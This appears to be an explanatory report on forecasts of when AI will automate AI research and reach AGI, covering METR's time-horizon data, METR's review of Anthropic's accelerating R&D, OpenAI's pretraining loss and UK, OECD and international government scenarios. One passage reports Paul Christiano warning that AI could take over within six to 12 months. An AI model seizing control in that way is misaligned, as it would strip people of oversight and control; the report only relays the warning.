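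The AI Futures Project expects automated coding to speed up AI research, which then produces better AI. Erdil doubts that this can happen through software alone. Researchers also need chips to run experiments and data about the real world, and faster coding provides neither. If a project takes four days of coding followed by six days of waiting for experiments, instant coding would still leave the six days of waiting, so the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast. Many important improvements also work only in very large training runs, so researchers can't discover them on a small scale.

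Erdil gave about a 10% chance of a software explosion within a decade, meaning that progress in algorithms would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

An AI capable of doing everyone's work would still need enough chips to do it. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research AI agents do. Erdil therefore expects AI to have little advantage in speed or cost on the last tasks it learns, and to need about as much computing power as the brains it replaces. By Erdil's estimate of a brain's computing power, Nvidia's data-center chips at the end of 2024 together matched about four million human brains. If current price trends continue, in about 20 years the world could afford enough chips to exceed the computing power of all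 human brains combined.

This last argument depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain, and AI can change companies' own research without replacing everyone first. The argument about experiments is harder to dismiss, and the AI Futures Project partly accepts it in its December model. Including experiments delayed the model's date by a year. In the model's median case, better research judgement alone doesn't cause runaway progress, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The group still gets much earlier dates because it expects companies to keep adding chips and AI with good judgement to learn more from each experiment.

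Revenue data so far supports the AI Futures Project's view. By April 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $10 billion and was still growing about tenfold a year. But one strong year for one company can't refute an opposing forecast that covers two decades, and the internet industry also had ten strong years before it slowed.

Better benchmark results are unlikely to settle the dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward AI that can do everything people do. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure the hard part can reasonably keep a late AGI forecast even if AI passes every benchmark on schedule.

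### Doubts about extrapolating time horizons

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are far too short to test the forecast directly. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. A requirement of one working year is about seven doublings above that limit. Even below 16 hours, the lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under three hours to over 12. Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and time.

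Errors in the human times probably have only a small effect on forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for failed attempts and uncertain times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the longer tasks, as Kokotajlo suspected. If METR did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

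A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a trend fitted from 2024 begins when the best models' horizons were still in the easier range, so the 89-day doubling time may be too fast to extrapolate to long tasks.

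The recent speed may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 results, attributes it to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once this training takes up a large share of a company's chips, it can't keep growing so fast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected a slowdown for the same reason. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the example with a one-year requirement would give May 2032 instead of August 2029. There was little sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when METR's updated results still showed exponential growth.

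Growth faster than exponential has less support. One reader of *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes in August 2025. The *AI 2027* authors have since conceded that 80% horizons grew more slowly than they expected. They still prefer a faster-than-exponential curve on theoretical grounds, which are reasonable for the distant future but give little indication of when growth will start to exceed an exponential rate.

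The most serious doubt is how well horizons on METR's tasks measure AI's ability to do real work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI fails at some tasks that take people seconds and quickly does others that would take people an extremely long time. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs.

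METR addressed part of this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result is stronger evidence against an early Superhuman AI Researcher than against an early AC, because a company could stop needing human programmers while still needing people to decide what to test.

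## How METR's review of Anthropic's internal data changed forecasts

METR's time horizons mostly cover released models, but in late 2026 METR also examined Anthropic's private data. On 5 November it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027. In August, even its most bullish member had not put the chance at 50% until the end of 2028. Other well-known commentators also shortened their timelines in November, though not all for the same reason. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, but the argument that this will lead to AGI in 2027 is much weaker.

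### What METR could see and publish

The review lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. It therefore depended on Anthropic's records of their performance.

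Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

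A House of Commons committee later asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

### What "twice as fast" compares

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks in October 2026 with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa notes that METR's team wasn't unanimous. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the comparison covered only well-specified tasks. Models could improve twice as fast at problems with checkable answers without improving that much faster at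 choosing which problems to work on.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how difficulty varies between benchmark tasks gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

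When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers a third explanation. OpenAI's ECI scores also started rising about twice as fast, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate this way until late 2025. Each company's scores accelerated once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same change a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then.

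This explanation fits the public data well, including the lower ratio for all developers. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted. That evidence may rule out the explanation, but outsiders can't check.

The scores don't clearly show a lasting change in the rate of progress either. dprkay (2026) replotted them in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits quite well. A jump matters less for forecasts than a faster rate. If an index rises by 15 points a year and has 45 points to go, it will take three years. A single jump of ten points cuts that to 28 months, while doubling the rate cuts it to 18. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has reached double the old rate only recently.

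### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

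One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave the result little weight.

Anthropic's own public risk report, published in August, had given a lower estimate, putting the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Mowshowitz's *AI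 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, in an amended S-1 filing (the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public). Its stated reasons were "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and specifically not what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate of the speed-up in October.

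### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much AI alone was speeding up progress. Lifland and colleagues put this at 1.7 times the historical rate. The figure is easy to check if speed-ups multiply and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Everything else then contributes a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. Starting from the benchmark estimate of 1.9 gives AI a factor of 1.67, and taking 80% of the extra speed from a doubling gives 1.8, so 1.7 is a fair summary of METR's view. But METR's uncertainty also applies to this figure. AI's factor would be only 1.2 if the overall speed-up were 1.3, and 2.4 if it were 3. If AI caused half of a doubling instead of 80%, its factor would be 1.4.

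Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The low figure makes sense given how little AI seemed to be helping in August, when Kokotajlo thought it made programmers about twice as fast. At that rate, a project with four days of coding and six days of waiting for experiments would take eight days instead of ten, a speed-up of only 1.25.

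Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They looked for mistakes in their model's settings and structure, but couldn't say with confidence why it had been so far off.

They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
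| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming that better software alone can cause runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the existing model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

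Most of the simple extrapolations assume that AI won't speed up its own development further, so their dates err on the late side. The employees' estimates may be too high, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. The February date gets later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

The agreement among these results is less impressive than the table suggests, because several of the methods use Anthropic's own data. Mowshowitz reports that Todd also projected nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027, but Todd did this by extending Anthropic's own automation graph, so his result confirms the arithmetic without adding new evidence.

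Selecting simulations that match METR's estimate shows what follows if METR is right. It doesn't show how strongly to believe METR. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress by at least 1.7. The forecaster thinks a review would report a figure that high 80% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it weren't. After such a report, the chance should be

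(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

which is a big increase but still leaves the claim more likely false than true. Getting above 50% would require a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less, or a higher starting probability. The AI Futures Project had good reasons to start higher than its model did, since it had already corrected that model several times and knew how uncertain the inputs were.

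All of the group's forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), their version of AGI, will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A forecaster at the upper end of that range has a median AGI forecast of 2027, the year in which *AI 2027* was set.

### Who else changed their mind in November

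Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, responded to METR's report with three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, said AI could take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. This is a warning about what could happen by November 2027, not a median date for AGI, so comparing it with an ordinary AGI forecast could overstate how much he changed his mind.

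Patel announced a change of mind on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence in the early 2030s at the soonest. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. This evidence is separate from METR's, and anyone can examine it because companies publish the proofs.

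Some people closer to the subject were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecasts, and argues that people who changed theirs a lot were catching up with what the companies had been saying for months. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

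Ege Erdil still expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil's forecast has still changed since April 2025, when Erdil expected AI that could do all remote work in about 2045. "Full automation" sounds at least as hard, so the date has moved at least five years earlier in 19 months. Erdil's probability of an explosion has changed even more, from about 10% in 2025 for a software explosion within a decade to about 20% now for an intelligence explosion within about two years. The 2025 definition required the stock of chips to no more than double, but the change in wording probably doesn't explain the whole increase. There is no evidence of how much of the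 shift came from METR's report.

The writer Ramez Naam wasn't persuaded that extrapolations from benchmarks describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how long a task their AI can complete inside the company. At an 80% success rate, the task length implied by benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

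A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 20 months at four months per doubling. The delay would be much longer if real-work horizons also grow more slowly, as Naam found at OpenAI between June and October. This is better evidence about messy tasks than METR's review, which covers well-specified ones. But it doesn't rule out an early SAR, because a company could get a lot of research done by splitting it into short tasks.

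### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Even if SAR arrives in 2027, turning it into AI that outperforms experts in every other field may require data from those fields. People with long timelines mostly doubt this second step, so a report about the first gives them little reason to change their minds.

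The usual reply is that a superhuman researcher would quickly build whatever comes next. Mowshowitz takes this view, and the AI Futures Project's model also treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research. That may be right, but METR's data don't test it. Patel's evidence is a little more relevant because mathematics is outside AI research. But proofs are unusually easy to check by computer, so success there is weaker evidence about medicine or management.

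Tadepalli also thinks that much of the acceleration may come from experimental compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, experimental compute growing at twice its usual rate would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no additional help from AI.

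This could explain part of a doubling but not most of it, since 1.24 is about 31% of a factor of two on the same logarithmic scale as before. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the speed-up from those chips would also be partly due to AI. The source of the speed-up still matters for forecasting, because Anthropic can't keep increasing its spending on chips at an ever faster rate.

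Another objection is that AI may help each researcher less than Tadepalli assumed. The earlier explainer assumed that AI made researchers seven times faster, which gave an overall speed-up of about 1.6. But Tadepalli later calculated that a company with a sevenfold speed-up should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI models, and few researchers would agree with that.

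OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with the newest AI, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect was probably somewhat larger, because the comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out any help that model already gave.

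Tadepalli's two figures, 1.24 for experimental compute and 1.12 for AI's help, multiply to about 1.4. That matches METR's estimate for all developers together and lies within the range that wouldn't have surprised METR. But if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast, a further factor of 1.4 remains unexplained. The objections are therefore most convincing as reasons to think that the speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, or that AI caused less than 80% of it.

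Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which regained a leading position with Gemini 4 even though its research automation is more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI assistance determined which company led, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This evidence is weaker because DeepMind has other advantages and its unreleased models may still trail.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

OpenAI made its own release of internal data later in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

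*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR with a colleague in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same part of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. On the fitted line, the loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

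OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw considers this the default explanation. It is consistent with OpenAI's president describing a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. It also fits the curve, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes shows little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Catch-up growth would end once OpenAI had used up the backlog, so extending the new slope for years would be a mistake.

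The change may also come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, has raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort comparisons between older and newer models if it didn't correct for this. But the tokenization change came long before February 2026, so it can't easily explain the recent fall.

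Even a correct loss curve doesn't capture much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about what loss leaves out.

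OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend, but general capability indexes stayed on theirs. In a note of 5 December, METR proposed that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, so a better base model may not bring an equally large gain once the model can reason at length. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. The loss data appeared after the AI Futures Project and Patel announced their new dates, so the data can't have caused those changes. The data make it less likely that Anthropic is the only company whose research has sped up.

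## Government reports and rapid-progress scenarios

Governments have made much less specific forecasts than METR or the AI Futures Project. The UK government, the OECD and the *International AI Safety Report* all describe it as plausible that AI will match or outperform people at cognitive work by 2030. None gives a median date for AGI, but the AI they describe as possible by 2030 has become much more capable since 2023. In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did name a year, but her evidence came from company leaders.

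### A possibility, a probability or a date

An official document can list rapid progress as something that might happen, say how likely it is, or adopt a date for it. Readers can mistake a listed possibility for a forecast. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 and publishes five scenarios, one of which has AGI arriving in 2029. If it raised its estimate to 40% three years later, it could publish the same five scenarios again, and readers couldn't tell from them that the estimate had risen.

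A probability of AGI by a given year is more informative, but it doesn't determine the median. A 20% chance by 2030 is consistent with a median of 2035 or 2080, depending on how the other 80% is spread. A government's view therefore can't be compared with independent forecasts and executives' dates until the government adopts a date.

### The UK's scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for 2030 in time for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) draws on conversations with more than 50 experts between April and September of that year. The experts' dates for a first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never happen. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to 10 years. GO-Science also cited surveys from 2011 to 2022, in which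 the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving fell between 2040 and 2068.

GO-Science didn't choose among these dates, which range from 2025 to never and so give almost no information about what it expected. It called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and warned that commercial incentives were very likely to influence what industry figures say, even in private.

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), GO-Science's longer account of the same scenarios, is dated January 2024, but GO-Science did not publish it until April 2025. The views in it are therefore 15 months older than its publication date.

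In June 2026 GO-Science rewrote the scenarios, again for 2030, in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The slowest and fastest scenarios in the two sets compare like this:

| Progress by 2030 | Written in 2023 | Written in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | AI struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close human oversight | AI writes nearly all code and completes technical tasks that would take an expert days |
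| Fastest | A company claims to have built AGI as 2030 approaches, and the evidence seems to support it | From 2029, leading AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The slowest scenario had to become more ambitious because it now starts from the models of 2026, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that GO-Science expects faster progress from here. The change in the fastest scenario is more informative. Almost three of the seven years had passed, so without surprising news, the most that AI could achieve by 2030 should have stayed the same or shrunk. GO-Science raised it instead, which suggests that its staff and advisers had come to think more was possible.

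Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 set scored the maximum of 5 for capability, but only one does in the 2026 set. GO-Science merged the two old scenarios because they overlapped, and added one in which AI is safer and most people keep their jobs. The change doesn't mean that the probability of maximum capability fell from 40% to 20%.

GO-Science also cut the capability score from 3 to 1 for another scenario, in which many companies and countries compete. But the scale is relative to the AI that exists at the time of writing. A 3 in 2023 meant AI that could make convincing long videos and clone voices, while a 1 in 2026 means AI that beats experts at programming.

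The 2026 edition still lists possibilities without estimating their likelihood, which GO-Science says is outside its scope. It says AGI could arrive before 2030 if current techniques scale fast enough, or well after 2030 if AI needs a fundamentally new approach. Its closest statement to a forecast is that roughly human-level systems are "likely" within a few years in some strategically important fields. It also advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, since AI could transform society before anyone agrees that AGI has been reached.

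The UK government's fastest scenario, called Take-Off, uses nearly the same standard as the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The scenario matches the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster, who in April 2026 put TED-AI at around mid-2029.

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. Dropping them is sensible for a stress test, because they put less strain on the health service, but it doesn't show that the department thinks they are unlikely.

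### How the international report's wording changed

The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned an international scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of May 2024, calls this "a much weaker concept" than AGI. The editions therefore discuss how fast AI is improving, not when AGI will arrive.

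The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out in January 2025. In the lecture slides *2025 AI Safety Report*, Knott quotes the first edition's main passage on the pace of progress. The second full edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

| Edition | Wording on the pace of progress | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and experts disagree "even in the near future" | Growth in computing power and data, benchmark scores |
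| January 2025 | The same three speeds, with disagreement "even in the coming months and years" | OpenAI's o3 results, as well as the earlier trends |
| February 2026 | Progress could "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically" | METR's time horizons, mathematics results, data-center investment, outside forecasts |

The wording barely changed between the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report, although the evidence had changed. *UK's International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed* (Jackson, 2025) highlights the result of OpenAI's o3 model on an abstract reasoning test that many experts had thought out of reach. OpenAI announced the result in December 2024, after the scientists had finished the report's main text. The company was reporting on its own model, but it reported a test result rather than a prediction.

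By October 2025 the scientists had decided that a yearly report was too slow to keep up with AI. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gave this as the reason for the first of the shorter "Key Updates". That judgement concerns how fast AI had been moving and doesn't imply a particular year for AGI.

The larger change came in 2026. In the interim edition, Bengio reported that some experts considered a slowdown "by far most likely". In the 2026 edition, a slowdown is one of several plausible outcomes, and Bengio and colleagues write that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. Looking back at the earlier range of speeds, they conclude that events since January 2025 have "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories". They cite gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and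 coding agents that reliably complete half-hour tasks, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

The estimates of what drives progress rose too. The 2024 edition estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year and that algorithms were becoming 1.5 to three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give growth of six to 12 times a year. The 2026 edition has computing power growing fivefold and efficiency two- to sixfold, or 10 to 30 times combined. But most of that increase comes from a different estimate of efficiency, which has a very wide range. The underlying studies suggest a gain of about threefold, which was already the top of the 2024 range.

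### A trend that was out of date on publication

The 2026 edition's extrapolation was conservative even at the time. AI agents could complete 30-minute tasks 80% of the time, and Bengio and colleagues assumed that this task length would double every seven months. They concluded that by 2030 AI could complete tasks lasting several days. METR's new task suite already showed a much faster trend, and in April the AI Futures Project adopted a doubling time of about four months.

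The difference is enormous over four years. If the horizon was 30 minutes at the start of 2026, by the start of 2030 it would be

- 0.5 × 2^(48/7) ≈ 58 hours, or about seven working days, if it doubles every seven months
- 0.5 × 2^(48/4) = 2,048 hours, or about one working year, if it doubles every four months

The international report suggests that there will be a useful agent by 2030. With a newer doubling time, the same method would project an agent that meets Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder.

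GO-Science used two different rates of progress in one document. In the introduction, the 50% time horizon rises from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. The evidence annex gives a doubling time of seven months, taken from an older METR paper. GO-Science warns that its scenarios aren't an extrapolation from any single benchmark, so the inconsistency probably didn't determine what happens in them. But policymakers would get a very different idea of how much time was left depending on which figure they used.

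### Borrowed probabilities and the OECD's scenarios

The 2026 international report does contain probabilities of very rapid progress, but they come from a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. If AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. (This presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the experts' figure was already higher.)

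Six years of progress in two would be three times the earlier pace. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier pace, and only on well-specified tasks, so the event hadn't happened by then. But METR compared Anthropic with its own pace in 2024 and 2025. If AI was already improving faster in those years than it had on average since 2018, the speed-up on the institute's measure would be more than twofold, and the superforecasters' 8% may already look low.

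Nine months before METR's review, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there was "minimal empirical understanding" of what happens when AI automates AI research. In the best test they could cite, AI agents beat people at two-hour research engineering tasks but lost to them at eight-hour ones.

For its descriptions of 2030, the 2026 edition relies on the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD gives four scenarios and calls all of them plausible:

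| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistance with longer computer tasks, but little ability to learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power every two years |
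| Progress accelerates | Everything a human remote worker can do, as well or better | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The historical comparisons show that technologies can follow any of these paths, but they don't show which one AI will follow. AI in the OECD's fastest scenario would meet many definitions of AGI, and reaching it would take no wholly new method. In that scenario, companies continue to scale up training, make some important algorithmic advances and get more and more help from AI in developing AI.

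GO-Science's scenarios appeared four months after the international report, and they assume more progress at both the slow and fast ends. Progress doesn't stall in any of them, and in Take-Off, AI outperforms experts instead of matching remote workers. A stall was already hard to defend by then, because the OECD's stall scenario has AI doing tasks in 2030 that take people hours, and AI could already do such tasks on METR's tests in February 2026, though only about half the time.

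### Officials who went further

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, finds that AI is competitive with or better than human experts in a growing number of fields. It also reports that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete doubles about every eight months. AISI considers it plausible that such progress will lead to widely acknowledged AGI "in the coming years".

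AISI's statement goes further than the international report, which avoids AGI. AISI has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023, so its statement rests on better evidence than most official ones. But the tests mainly cover security-relevant skills such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Extending those results to AGI is AISI's judgement, and it gave no year or probability.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The recommendation named no year and can't be treated as a forecast, because support for such a programme depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within a decade at 10% could still support the programme if they think losing the race would be disastrous.

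At an EU budget conference in May 2025, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials had thought AI would "approach human reasoning" only around 2050, and that they now expected this in 2026. Taken literally, her statement means the Commission's forecast moved 24 years earlier in about five years.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter that November in which scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the remark. According to the letter, when researchers asked for the evidence behind the new date, the Commission pointed to statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

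Much of the 24-year change may therefore come from using a different source. The old date of 2050 resembles the results of researcher surveys, and the new one is close to Anthropic's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027. The whole shift could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if an official stopped quoting researchers and started quoting executives. No one can check the date either, because there is no agreed test for "approach human reasoning".

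GO-Science has cited company leaders more carefully. Its 2026 edition reports, citing an essay by Altman, that AI companies confidently claim to know how to build AGI, and immediately adds that experts disagree about what is needed.

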